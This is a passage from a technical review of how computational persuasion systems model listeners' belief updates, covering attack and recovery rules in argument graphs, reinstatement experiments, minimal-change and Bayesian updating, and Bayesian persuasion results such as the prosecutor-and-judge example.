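$$k_{\text{init}}(A) = \prod_{B \text{ attacks } A} \bigl(1 - \text{init}(B)\bigr)$$

Two attackers believed at 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The researchers chose a product because a sum of beliefs can exceed 1, and because a maximum or an average does not reflect how many attackers there are. If the listener initially believes at least one attacker above 0.5, then

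$$\text{att}(A) = \text{init}(A) \times k_{\text{init}}(A)$$

and otherwise attacked belief equals initial belief. For recovery, the system calculates a second coefficient, $k_{\text{reinst}}(A)$, in the same way from the attackers' reinstated beliefs. If A has attackers and all of them have ended at or below 0.5, then

$$\text{reinst}(A) = \text{att}(A) + k_{\text{reinst}}(A) \times \bigl(1 - \text{att}(A)\bigr)$$

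and otherwise there is no recovery, so reinstated belief equals attacked belief.

Both steps are refinements in which $k$ varies with belief in the attacker. An attacker believed at 0.6 reduces belief in its target by 60%. If later replies reduce belief in that attacker to 0.2, belief in the target then rises by 80% of its distance to 1.

The product gives odd results near the threshold. Ten attackers, each believed at 0.5, have no effect on an argument believed at 0.8. If belief in one of them rises to 0.51, the product over all ten applies, and belief in the argument drops below 0.001.

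### Does the rule make recovery partial?

Hadoux and colleagues state that reinstated belief should be lower than initial belief, and they illustrate the rule with a chain whose initial beliefs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Call these arguments A, B and C, with C attacking B and B attacking A. The attacked beliefs are:

- C: 0.7, since nothing attacks it
- B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18
- A: 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32

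In the published table, the recovery step then gives B a value of 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.426. With this value, the reinstated belief in A is 0.32 + 0.574 × 0.68 = 0.71, a little below the initial 0.8. That looks like the partial recovery the researchers wanted.

But B should not recover. Its attacker C still has a belief of 0.7, and the definition allows recovery only if every attacker has ended at or below 0.5. Applied literally, the definition leaves B at 0.18, so the result for A is

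$$0.32 + 0.82 \times 0.68 \approx 0.88$$

The defended argument ends above its starting value of 0.8. The journal version by Hadoux and colleagues has the same definition and table, so the mismatch remains.

The assumption also fails if we follow the table instead of the definition. If belief in C is 0.9 rather than 0.7, the table's method also raises belief in A above its starting point, to about 0.90. The result is worse in the extreme case, where a listener believes A only to degree 0.1, hears an objection they believe to degree 0.9, and then hears a reply that convinces them completely. Both methods give this listener a final belief of 1 in A, even though the reply only defeated one reason against A and gave no new reason for it.

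The recovery formula causes this because it moves belief towards 1, whatever the listener thought at the start. It has the form of the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs, either that A survives the attack or that all its attackers fail. A failed objection therefore counts as a fresh reason to believe A. A modeller who wants recovery to stop at the starting point could move belief back towards its initial value:

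$$\text{att}(A) + k_{\text{reinst}}(A) \times \bigl(\text{init}(A) - \text{att}(A)\bigr)$$

Using the literal value of 0.18 for B gives 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.48 = 0.71, which happens to match the published figure. So the researchers assume that people show partial recovery, but their formula does not guarantee it.

### The experiment behind the assumption

As evidence for partial recovery, Hadoux and colleagues cite an experiment by Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), reported in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. According to *Reasoning on conflicting information*, a later empirical study, the experiment was the first to test whether people judge arguments as the formal theories predict.

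The researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person worked through six sets of three short arguments, such as:

- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery has not been changed.

For each set, participants saw A alone, then A with B, then all three. Each time they rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the reply. The reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost after the attack, and the remaining gap was statistically significant (p = .007).

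A second study, with 47 people and four new sets of arguments, also found partial recovery. Some participants saw two replies that contradicted each other. For example, B relied on Cody being a bird, and the replies were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. The cautious reasoner described earlier accepts neither reply and so has no defence for A. Yet these participants regained about as much confidence as those who saw a single reply, presumably because both replies imply that Cody is not a bird.

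Rahwan and colleagues found that ruling out an objection left confidence below its starting level. They had thought confidence might rise above that level, as it does under the literal rule on the chain above. They suggest that people in such experiments may hold back their own doubts until the experimenter raises an objection, or that hearing one objection may lead people to look for more. They conclude that a persuasive system may do better to avoid topics that bring up an objection, even one it can answer.

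A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the replies did not fully defeat the objections. A separate group of 18 people rated the conclusion of B at 5.1 when they saw B alone and at 4.1 when they also saw C. On this scale, 4 means "as false as true". If an objection still seems about as likely to be true as false, any sensible graded rule should leave belief in A below its starting point. The experiment therefore can't show how far belief recovers once a listener has dropped the objection altogether.

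The main finding has held up in a larger sample. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the procedure online with two extra sets of arguments. Among the 103 people who completed it, the average rating of A was 5.61 when A was shown alone and 5.21 after the reply. They also tested the idea that a new objection brings out doubts people had been holding back. If so, ratings should stay higher when all three arguments are shown at once, because no objection comes as a surprise. The average in that case was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. Another group first read general statements covering everything that might come up, such as that a battery works if someone changed it the same day. Their ratings were higher both before the attack and after the reply, but fell by about the same amount.

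Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that some participants may have understood the arguments as forming a different graph from the one the experimenters intended. "The battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so a reader could take A and B to attack each other, and likewise B and C. A is then no longer clearly the winner, and a lower rating for it is reasonable. Participants also always saw A first, so the order of presentation is another possible cause of the drop in its rating. These objections matter most to theorists who want to use the result as a principle of good reasoning. A persuasion system only has to predict the drop, but predicting when it will occur in a new dialogue requires the right explanation.

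Rescaling the original ratings to 0–1 allows a rough comparison with the update rules. The averages of 5.9, 4.0 and 5.2 become about 0.82, 0.50 and 0.70. The attack removed 39% of the belief in A, and the reply removed 40% of the doubt left after the attack, so $k$ is about 0.4 in both directions. With $k = 0.75$, the attack would have lowered the average rating to about 2.2 instead of 4.0.

The rule by Hadoux and colleagues fits these averages no better. Belief in B alone was about 0.68, so the rule predicts that belief in A falls to 0.82 × 0.32 = 0.26, well below the observed 0.50. After the reply, belief in B was about 0.52, just above the threshold, so the rule predicts no recovery. The experiment supports the general idea of partial recovery but not the formula. These averages can't refute the rule, though, because it describes individuals and different people rated A and B.

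### Reluctance, fatigue and backfire

Under the rules so far, listeners with the same beliefs respond to an argument in the same way. Hunter, Polberg and Potyka (2019), in *Delegated Updates in Epistemic Graphs for Opponent Modelling*, add a way to model people who resist changing their minds or are unusually open to it. The updates are called "delegated" because the new rule uses an existing, simpler rule for part of the calculation.

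The simpler rule first gives the belief $H(A)$ that the listener would reach under ideal conditions, with no fatigue or resistance. A second function then supplies an *effect value* $\delta$, which scales the change:

$$P'(A) = P(A) + \delta\,\bigl(H(A) - P(A)\bigr)$$

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the system uses the nearer limit. An effect value between 0 and 1 describes a reluctant listener, and a value above 1 describes a susceptible one. At 0, the listener's belief never changes. A negative value produces a *backfire effect*, in which the listener's belief shifts away from what the system says. Refinement by A is the special case in which $H(A)$ is 1 and $\delta$ is $k$.

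In one example, a listener believes A to degree 0.9 and B to degree 0.1, and never believes both to a degree above 0.5. New information should raise belief in B to 0.7, which would force belief in A down to 0.5. If the listener makes only half of each change, belief in B rises to 0.4 and belief in A falls to 0.7.

Effect values can differ between arguments. Hunter and colleagues return to the picnic in the hay field, where John's friend Peter has heard that John took an antihistamine. Peter believes to degree 0.9 that John will enjoy himself and to degree 0.1 that hay fever will spoil the day. Then he sees John sneezing, with red and swollen eyes. Ideally, the two degrees of belief would swap. If an effect value of 0.25 applies to everything, belief in the hay fever argument rises only to 0.3 and belief in a good time falls only to 0.7. If it applies to everything except what Peter has just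 observed, belief in the hay fever argument rises to 0.9, but belief in a good time still falls only to 0.7. Those beliefs conflict, but people sometimes accept a fact before they accept what follows from it.

The effect can also weaken with distance in the graph. Another example uses a chain of seven arguments about compulsory flu vaccination for healthcare staff, with the persuasion goal at one end and an initial belief in the goal of 0.1. Under a standard update, this belief rises to 1 whether the persuader posits the defender two, four or six steps away, which is implausible for a remark about how few people use hand disinfectant. With an effect value that shrinks by a fifth at each step, the belief rises to 0.68, 0.47 or 0.34 respectively, so the persuader should choose the nearest defender.

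Repetition can also be modelled, as in the example of a school student who likes junk food and starts with a belief of 0.3 in the argument that it is bad for his health and he should stop eating it. Parents, a coach and a doctor repeat the message, and the effect value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to −0.3 as he gets annoyed. His belief rises to 0.65 and then 0.685 before falling to 0.59. Under refinement, repetition with $k$ between 0 and 1 can only raise belief.

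Hunter and colleagues invented almost all of these numbers. One of their tables, for a tired user on a sunny August afternoon, gives an effect value of −0.6 to suggesting the gym as the first move and 1 to suggesting a picnic in the park. They assume a system could learn such values from earlier conversations with the user and similar people, but leave the method for later work.

The only susceptibility values based on data come from online debates. They are 0.033, 0.051, 0.058 and 0.053 for the first four exchanges, and almost zero for the fifth. But the original figures are success rates, the share of discussions in which someone changed their mind, and Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the same as susceptibility. A 5% success rate could mean that one person in twenty changed their mind completely and the other nineteen not at all, rather than that everyone moved 5% of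 the way.

### Where would a value of k come from?

Refinement needs a value of $k$, but the argument graph and the belief state do not determine one. The 0.75 in the ambivalent rule represents partial acceptance and is not estimated from data. The choice matters because $k$ has to account for everything that makes one posit more effective than another, including the quality of the argument and the listener's trust in the speaker. If $k$ is constant, a good argument and a poor one remove the same share of doubt, provided the listener believes no attacker of either.

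Hadoux and colleagues calculate the coefficient from beliefs in the attackers, which a survey can measure, instead of choosing a constant. If the beliefs are independent and every attack is decisive, their formula for attacked belief gives the probability that A holds and none of its attackers does. Independence is a strong assumption for arguments on the same topic, and listeners often treat attacks as less than decisive, but a researcher can check both conditions. Under the recovery formula, a failed objection counts as support for A, but the experiments give no reason why it should.

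The remaining option is to estimate $k$ from people's beliefs before and after a posit. One pair of ratings always yields some value, so testing the rule requires checking whether that value also predicts the responses of listeners with different initial beliefs. With $k = 0.75$, someone who believes an argument to degree 0.2 should move up by 0.6 on hearing it, and someone at 0.8 should move up by 0.15. A constant $k$ implies that the firmest disbelievers shift the most.

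However, no single $k$ between 0 and 1 fits one of Hunter and colleagues' own examples. A doctor tells three parents that the children's flu vaccine no longer contains thimerosal, a mercury compound. A parent who somewhat disagreed that the vaccine is safe now somewhat agrees. A parent who strongly disagreed accepts the correction but still disagrees. A third parent rejects the correction and ends up less convinced of the vaccine's safety than before. A separate effect value for each parent would fit, but the system would need those values before the doctor speaks.

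## Changing belief as little as possible, and changing it by Bayes' theorem

To use refinement, a modeller has to choose the share $k$ and decide which other beliefs a posit changes. A second family of update rules replaces both choices with the assumption that people who learn something change their beliefs no more than they have to. The modeller states a constraint that the listener's beliefs must satisfy after the move, such as "belief in A is 1", and the rule selects the nearest belief state that satisfies it. The predicted beliefs depend on how the modeller measures distance.

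### Measuring the distance between belief states

Potyka and colleagues compare two standard measures. Write $P$ for the belief state before the update and $P'$ for a candidate afterwards. The *least-squares distance* squares the change in the probability of each set of arguments and adds up the results:

$$d_2(P, P') = \sum_{X \subseteq \mathcal{A}} \bigl(P(X) - P'(X)\bigr)^2$$

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios instead of differences. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, weighted by the new probabilities:

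$$d_{KL}(P', P) = \sum_{X \subseteq \mathcal{A}} P'(X) \log \frac{P'(X)}{P(X)}$$

A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 under least squares, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence registers the first as a doubling. (The published definition has $P$ and $P'$ the other way round. In that order the distance is infinite whenever a possible case drops to zero, so the rule could never make a doubtful listener certain. The paper's own figures fit the order given here.)

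Potyka and colleagues then set four requirements for an update operator, which takes a belief state and a set of constraints:

- *Success*: if some belief state satisfies all the constraints, the operator returns one that does.
- *Failure*: if none does, the operator reports a failure instead of a belief state.
- *Representation invariance*: constraints that mean the same give the same result, however the modeller writes them.
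- *Idempotence*: repeating an update changes nothing more.

Hunter's strict rule violates success because the listener can reject a posit, and the ambivalent rule also violates idempotence. The requirements therefore suit information the listener has already accepted, but they don't help to predict whether the listener will accept new information.

### One listener, three results

The worked example uses the belief state given earlier for Kim, who believes X to degree 0.6 and Y to degree 0.7. No arrow connects the two arguments. Suppose Kim comes to accept X completely.

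| Arguments accepted | Before | Least squares | Kullback-Leibler | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Y only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| *Belief in Y* | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Every rule must move the same 0.4 of probability out of "neither" and "Y only", and the rules differ only in where they put it. Least squares adds 0.2 to each remaining row, because equal changes have the smallest sum of squares. Kullback-Leibler divides the 0.4 in proportion to the remaining rows' current probabilities, so "X and Y" gains twice as much as "X only". Both rules lower Kim's belief in Y. Potyka and colleagues find that counterintuitive, since X has nothing to do with Y, and they use a two-stage rule to prevent it.

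### The two-stage rule

Stage one compares only the beliefs in single arguments:

$$d_{At}(P, P') = \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl(P(A) - P'(A)\bigr)^2$$

Stage one keeps every belief state that satisfies the constraints and is as close as possible to the original. Kim's belief in X has to rise by 0.4, but nothing requires a change in Y, so stage one leaves belief in Y at 0.7.

Often many belief states tie at this point. Suppose Kim notices a conflict between X and Y, and the modeller imposes coherence, so that the two beliefs may add up to at most 1. They now add up to 1.3. The cheapest repair lowers each by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55, but many distributions have those two totals. Stage two picks the one closest to the old distribution by ordinary least squares. Here it moves 0.15 from "X and Y" to "neither" and leaves the other rows alone. (The published figures are off by 0.01 in each row,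 probably because a numerical solver produced them.)

The rule is fast because a system that stores one number per argument can skip stage two. The stage-one distance depends only on those numbers, and so does any constraint on a weighted sum of beliefs in single arguments. The system therefore only has to minimise a sum of squares with one unknown per argument. Standard algorithms do this in polynomial time, so the running time grows like a fixed power of the number of arguments instead of doubling with each new one.

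Ordinary least squares does not allow this shortcut. Lee has the same beliefs as Kim, 0.6 in X and 0.7 in Y, but never accepts X without Y. If belief in X drops to 0.5, ordinary least squares leaves Kim's belief in Y at 0.7 but lowers Lee's to 0.65. A system that stored only the two starting beliefs would not have enough information to predict which result applies. The two-stage rule gives 0.7 for both Kim and Lee.

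The saving matters for large graphs such as the tuition-fee graph, which has 106 arguments. In *Updating Belief in Arguments in Epistemic Graphs*, Hunter, Polberg and Potyka (2018) ran least-squares updates on full distributions. These took a few seconds for problems with 15 arguments and up to a minute for those with 20, and the time rose steeply beyond 20.

### Updates in epistemic graphs

In an epistemic graph, the modeller's constraints must hold after every update, so a change in one belief can force changes in others. In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, Terry is on a train and believes to degree 0.45, based on the timetable, that it will arrive on time. He has two doubts, believing to degree 0.65 that this service usually runs late and to degree 0.2 that the train is going slower than normal. Another passenger then tells him that the live travel app lists the train as on time,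 and Terry accepts this.

Once Terry fully believes the app's listing, his constraints require his belief in the timetable argument plus half his belief in each doubt to equal 1. The total is currently 0.875. Ordinary least squares makes up the difference partly by raising his belief that the train is going slowly from 0.2 to 0.36, which is odd because he has just heard that the train is on time. The two-stage rule raises his belief in the timetable argument to 0.575 and leaves his belief in both doubts unchanged.

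That version of the rule adds up absolute differences in stage one. The polynomial-time version uses squared differences, which would spread the change over all three arguments and still raise Terry's belief that the train is going slowly, to about 0.24. But squaring guarantees a single answer for each argument, whereas absolute differences would make every way of dividing Kim's reduction of 0.3 between X and Y equally good.

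A longer example follows Morgan, a smoker, through a whole dialogue. Only Morgan's ratings, not the system's posits, directly change the user model. When the system posits that a healthy eating course can help with weight, Morgan rates this argument at 0.75. One constraint limits the worry about gaining weight to 1 minus that rating, so the worry falls from 0.875 to 0.25. The goal is the claim that giving up smoking will be good for Morgan's health. Another constraint sets belief in this goal at 1 minus a weighted sum of three worries, in which the worry about gaining weight has a coefficient of three fifths. Belief in the goal therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.675, although the system has not asked about it again.

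The dialogue also contains a case of failure that its designers seem to have missed. Morgan starts by rating the goal at 0.125, but every belief state that satisfies the constraints puts it at 0.2 or higher. By the failure requirement, the system should have no belief state after the user's first answer, but the published table gives 0.25. Hunter and colleagues recognise that a user's answers may contradict the constraints and suggest leaving out the offending one, but they postpone the question of how to learn and revise constraints.

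Constraints that use "or" or a strict inequality may not pick out a single nearest state. If a belief of 0.5 has to become either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, the two nearest states are equally close. If it only has to differ from 0.5, there is no nearest state, because 0.51 is closer than 0.52, 0.501 is closer still, and so on. Jill's constraint about the travel app can also leave no nearest state, since it requires a belief above 0.5. Hunter and colleagues suggest avoiding this by adding a small margin, such as requiring at least 0.51.

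### Should belief in an unconnected argument change?

The Kullback-Leibler result for Kim is exactly what conditioning on X gives. To see why, let $Q$ be Kim's belief state after conditioning on X. For every candidate $P'$ that gives X a probability of 1,

$$d_{KL}(P', P) = d_{KL}(P', Q) + \log \frac{1}{P(X)}$$

where $P(X)$ is Kim's old belief in X, 0.6. The last term is the same for every candidate. The term before it is zero if $P'$ equals $Q$ and positive otherwise, so $Q$ is the nearest state. If the constraint raises belief in X only to some $q$ below 1, minimising the same distance gives *Jeffrey's rule*, the usual extension of conditioning to uncertain evidence:

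$$P'(Y) = q\,P(Y \mid X) + (1-q)\,P(Y \mid \text{not } X)$$

A Bayesian can defend the fall in Y. If Kim's beliefs in X and Y were independent, the probability of "X and Y" would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but it is 0.4. Kim already thinks Y slightly less likely if X holds (0.67) than if it doesn't (0.75), so accepting X is weak evidence against Y. On this view, a modeller who considers the arguments unrelated should have started from a different distribution, with 0.42 for both, 0.18 for X only, 0.28 for Y only and 0.12 for neither. Conditioning that distribution on X leaves Y at 0.7.

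This defence does not cover least squares, which would lower belief in Y from 0.7 to 0.62 even in the independent case. Levinstein gives a more dramatic example in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*. You are almost sure that a car behind a door is blue, and you give a probability of 0.0005 that ghosts exist, whatever the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. Least squares adds nearly the same large amount to "red car and ghosts" as to "red car and no ghosts", so you end up about 47% sure that ghosts exist. Jeffrey's rule leaves that belief at 0.0005.

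Levinstein criticises *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, in which Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derive the least-squares rule from the aim of having accurate beliefs. They measure inaccuracy by squared error and choose the new beliefs with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from the old beliefs. This method yields conditioning when the evidence rules out some possibilities, and least squares when the evidence only fixes how strongly to believe something. They accept that least squares does not turn into conditioning as the required belief approaches 1, because they regard a constraint on belief as a different kind of evidence from evidence that eliminates possibilities. Levinstein concludes that squared error is the wrong measure of inaccuracy. The ghost example makes this the more convincing position and also counts against using ordinary least squares in a persuasion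 system.

The choice between the two-stage rule and conditioning depends on whether one trusts the graph or the distribution. Hunter and colleagues give reasons not to rely on the graph alone in their paper on delegated updates. Chains of attack and support can link arguments that no single arrow connects, and a listener may see connections that the expert who drew the graph did not. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that two beliefs are unrelated.

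The distribution is no more reliable if the modeller made up its correlations. The tuition-fee survey estimated each argument separately, so a gap between 0.40 and 0.42 in a distribution built from it would mean nothing, and keeping Y fixed would be the sensible default. But if the modeller has evidence for Lee's distribution, the two-stage rule ignores it. After Lee accepts X, conditioning raises Y to 1, while the two-stage rule keeps Y at 0.7 and so raises the probability of "X only" from zero to 0.3.

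### Making a listener accept an argument, and finding out that they do

For Kim, the two-stage rule gives the same result as refinement with $k = 1$. The two families overlap more widely than this. Hunter and Potyka (2017), in *Updating Probabilistic Epistemic States in Persuasion Dialogues*, report that suitable distances and constraints can reproduce the naive, trusting and strict rules. Conditioning is the real outlier. Their example of refinement starts with these probabilities, with the arguments again renamed X and Y:

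| Arguments accepted | Before | Refinement by X, $k = 1$ | Conditioning on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| X only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Y only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Belief in Y* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Belief in Y rises under conditioning because X and Y tend to go together here. Refinement ignores this.

Full refinement is based on an operation philosophers call *imaging*, which David Lewis proposed in 1976. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) contrasts it with conditioning, which shares the total probability of the excluded cases among the remaining ones in proportion to their existing probabilities. Imaging instead moves each excluded case's probability to the remaining case most similar to it. In refinement by X, the most similar case is the same set of arguments with X added.

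Conditioning estimates what a listener believes if they turn out to accept X, while imaging estimates what they would believe if something made them accept X and changed nothing else. Suppose that people who think yoga relieves anxiety also tend to believe in homeopathy. When a user answers "yes" to a question about yoga, the system should raise its estimate that they believe in homeopathy, as conditioning does. But if the system has just talked a sceptical user into trying yoga, it has no reason to raise that estimate. On this reasoning, conditioning suits the answers to queries, and refinement or the two-stage rule suits posits that succeed.

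Refinement treats the posit as an instruction to accept an argument, which the listener follows to the extent that $k$ allows. Minimal change treats it as a constraint that the new beliefs have to meet, and conditioning treats it as evidence. But the listener observes that the persuader stated X, and conditioning on X itself skips the step of judging how strongly that statement supports X, which depends on who the persuader is and what they want.

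Conditioning also cannot handle a listener who is certain that an argument is wrong. *Imaginary Kinematics* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) describes Celeste, a swimmer who is sure that all swans are white or grey until a sailor tells her that people have seen black swans nearby. Updating her beliefs by Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero, and Jeffrey's rule fails for the same reason, but imaging still gives an answer. The problem also arises in persuasion. In the tuition-fee dialogue, the user whose belief in the goal ended at 0.19 had started at exactly 0. A modeller who prefers conditioning has to treat such a rating as a small positive number.

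### How people ought to update, and how they do

Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument concerns how a rational person should change their beliefs, but a persuasion system needs to know how its users will change theirs, which may differ. Hunter and colleagues contrast a judge, whom a persuader can expect to follow rules of good reasoning, with a smoker, who need not follow any. The case for the two-stage rule depends on the claim that people's belief in Y would stay the same. Potyka and colleagues offer this claim as an intuition and report no experiment on it.

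Conditioning has been tested more directly. It implies that when someone learns X, their belief in Y should match the probability they would have given Y beforehand if asked to suppose that X were true. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which the two differed substantially. Supposing that something was true affected people's other beliefs less than learning that it was true. A persuasion system has to predict how people actually change their beliefs, even if a Bayesian could say that they should have been more consistent. If the system asked users how likely Y would be supposing X were true, it would tend to underestimate how much convincing them of X would change their belief in Y.

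The departure from conditioning may sometimes be reasonable. Conditioning on a claim leaves all probabilities given that claim unchanged. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that these probabilities should change when a person learns that something is true and, in doing so, revises their view of what makes it true. Arguments often have this effect because they supply reasons. A listener may have thought that if bananas are the better snack, it is because of their fibre. If the persuader convinces them that the reason is lasting energy, their probability that a banana will help with the afternoon's work, given that bananas are the better snack, should rise.

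An experiment to compare the rules would need arguments for which the rules make clearly different predictions. Kim's belief in Y ends at 0.6, 0.67 or 0.7 depending on the rule, and such small differences would be hard to detect in people's ratings. The predictions are further apart when the arguments are linked as strongly as Lee's, at 0.8 for least squares, 1 for conditioning and 0.7 for the two-stage rule.

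## An argument as evidence from someone who wants to persuade

A Bayesian listener who treats the persuader's statement as evidence has to estimate how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. This depends on the argument's content and the speaker's reliability and motives.

### The likelihood ratio of an argument

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, started from the content of arguments because they wanted to explain why some that textbooks list as fallacies are still convincing. A standard example is the argument from ignorance, such as the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, compare it with the argument that a drug is safe because 50 studies in a medical journal found no side effects. Both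 arguments infer a claim from a lack of evidence against it, but the second is much stronger.

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Nobody would have disproved ghosts whether or not they exist, so the lack of a disproof has a ratio close to 1. Fifty studies would probably have found side effects if the drug had any, so the fact that they found none has a high ratio. Because listeners start from different odds, two of them can hear the same argument and end up with different beliefs.

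This gives a different pattern from refinement, in which a posit removes a fixed share $k$ of the listener's doubt. For an argument with a ratio of 4:

| Belief before | Belief after | Share of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 71% |

Refinement would put the same percentage in every row, because every listener would give up the same share of their doubt. On the Bayesian account, firm disbelievers give up a smaller share than other listeners, like the parent who accepted the doctor's correction about thimerosal but still thought the flu vaccine was unsafe.

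Hahn and colleagues then add the speaker. Let $r$ be the probability that the source is reliable. The probability of hearing the report if the claim H is true is an average over the two possibilities:

$$P(\text{report} \mid H) = r\,P(\text{report} \mid H, \text{reliable}) + (1-r)\,P(\text{report} \mid H, \text{unreliable})$$

Replacing H with "not H" in the same formula gives the denominator of the ratio. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 and an unreliable source makes the report half the time, whether or not the claim is true. If a reliable source would make it with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the ratio falls from 9 to 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Stronger evidence helps only a little, since a ratio of 99 falls to about 3.9 and even conclusive proof gives only 0.8/0.2 = 4. A listener who starts with a belief of 0.5 will therefore never go above 0.8 on this source's report.

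Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine content and source in this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which Dave tells Jimmy, for example, that a drug is safe. Dave cites either one experiment or fifty, which he read about either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Both the evidence and the source mattered, and strong evidence helped more when the source was good, which is the direction the theory predicts. This supports the formula only modestly, because many other rules would produce the same pattern on such a scale, and because the students rated how convinced someone else should be.

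### What the speaker would have said anyway

A reliable speaker can still mislead by choosing what to report. In the table above, an argument with a ratio of 4 raised a listener's belief from 0.3 to 0.63.

Now suppose the same argument comes from a speaker who wants the listener to accept the claim and has searched for an argument to support it. This speaker would have found an argument this good with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. The listener learns only that the search succeeded, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so belief rises to about 0.33.

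An argument from a persuader can be weak evidence even when the persuader reports a genuine study accurately. Suppose a single study of a diet comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the diet works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A favourable result from a study picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 4. A campaigner who has ten independent studies and shows one favourable result would almost certainly have one to show if the diet works, but would also have one with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, about 0.89, if it doesn't. This reduces the ratio to about 1.12.

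An automated persuasion system's designers choose its goal in advance, so it will argue for the banana whether or not bananas are the better snack. The fact that it favours bananas therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The user can still learn from its arguments, particularly from any premises they can check.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a listener who understands all this can still be persuaded. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, so with no further information the judge always acquits.

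The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce convictions 30% of the time. The best one for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. For 100 defendants:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
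|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The investigation incriminates 60 of 100 defendants. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The conviction rate is therefore 60%, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and correctly estimates the probability of guilt in every case. But the investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate, since 70 of the 100 are correct, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

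The prosecutor can't do better because a Bayesian's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since the judge needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict, no investigation can lead to conviction more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this requirement on the average is the only limit on a persuader who can design any investigation.

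An obvious measure of a persuasion system's success is the *belief shift*, the listener's belief in the goal after the dialogue minus the belief before it. The limit implies that if the listener is Bayesian and shares the persuader's prior, the expected belief shift is zero, whatever evidence the persuader arranges to produce. The prosecutor gains only because the judge's action changes when belief reaches 0.5. A persuader who wants to raise average belief needs a listener who starts with different beliefs or doesn't update by Bayes' theorem. The first case includes honest correction. For example, a doctor who has good grounds for believing a vaccine is safe can expect informative evidence to raise a sceptical patient's belief that it is.

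The result also depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't hide or alter the investigation's outcome. Without commitment, the prosecutor would report incriminating evidence every time, so the report would have a ratio of 1, and a judge who understood this would acquit all 100 defendants. A persuasion system is closer to a prosecutor without commitment, since it picks its posits from a graph of arguments it already holds. Its designers could publish the selection rule and bind the system to it, but that would help only with users who understood the rule.

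### Listeners who update with a bias

People often change their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study what a persuader can gain from this. Their main illustration is a *conservative Bayesian*, who moves only part of the way:

$$\text{new belief} = \alpha \times \text{old belief} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{Bayesian belief}$$

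Suppose the judge has $\alpha = 0.5$. Evidence must then justify a belief of 0.7 to raise the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5. The bias protects the judge at first, because one investigation can produce convictions at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the time.

It also gives the prosecutor a second chance. A Bayesian judge who sees conclusive evidence of innocence lowers their belief in guilt to 0 and keeps it there, but the conservative judge lowers it only to 0.15. The prosecutor can then order another test, which always incriminates the guilty and incriminates about 3% of the innocent. A positive result would move a Bayesian from 0.15 to 0.85. The conservative judge moves halfway, to 0.5, and convicts. The overall conviction rate rises to about 45%, and all the extra convictions are of people the first investigation had cleared. A series of investigations never beats the best single one against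 a Bayesian judge, a result that Azrieli and Das credit to Kamenica and Gentzkow. Azrieli and Das prove that the prosecutor always gains from a series against a conservative judge.

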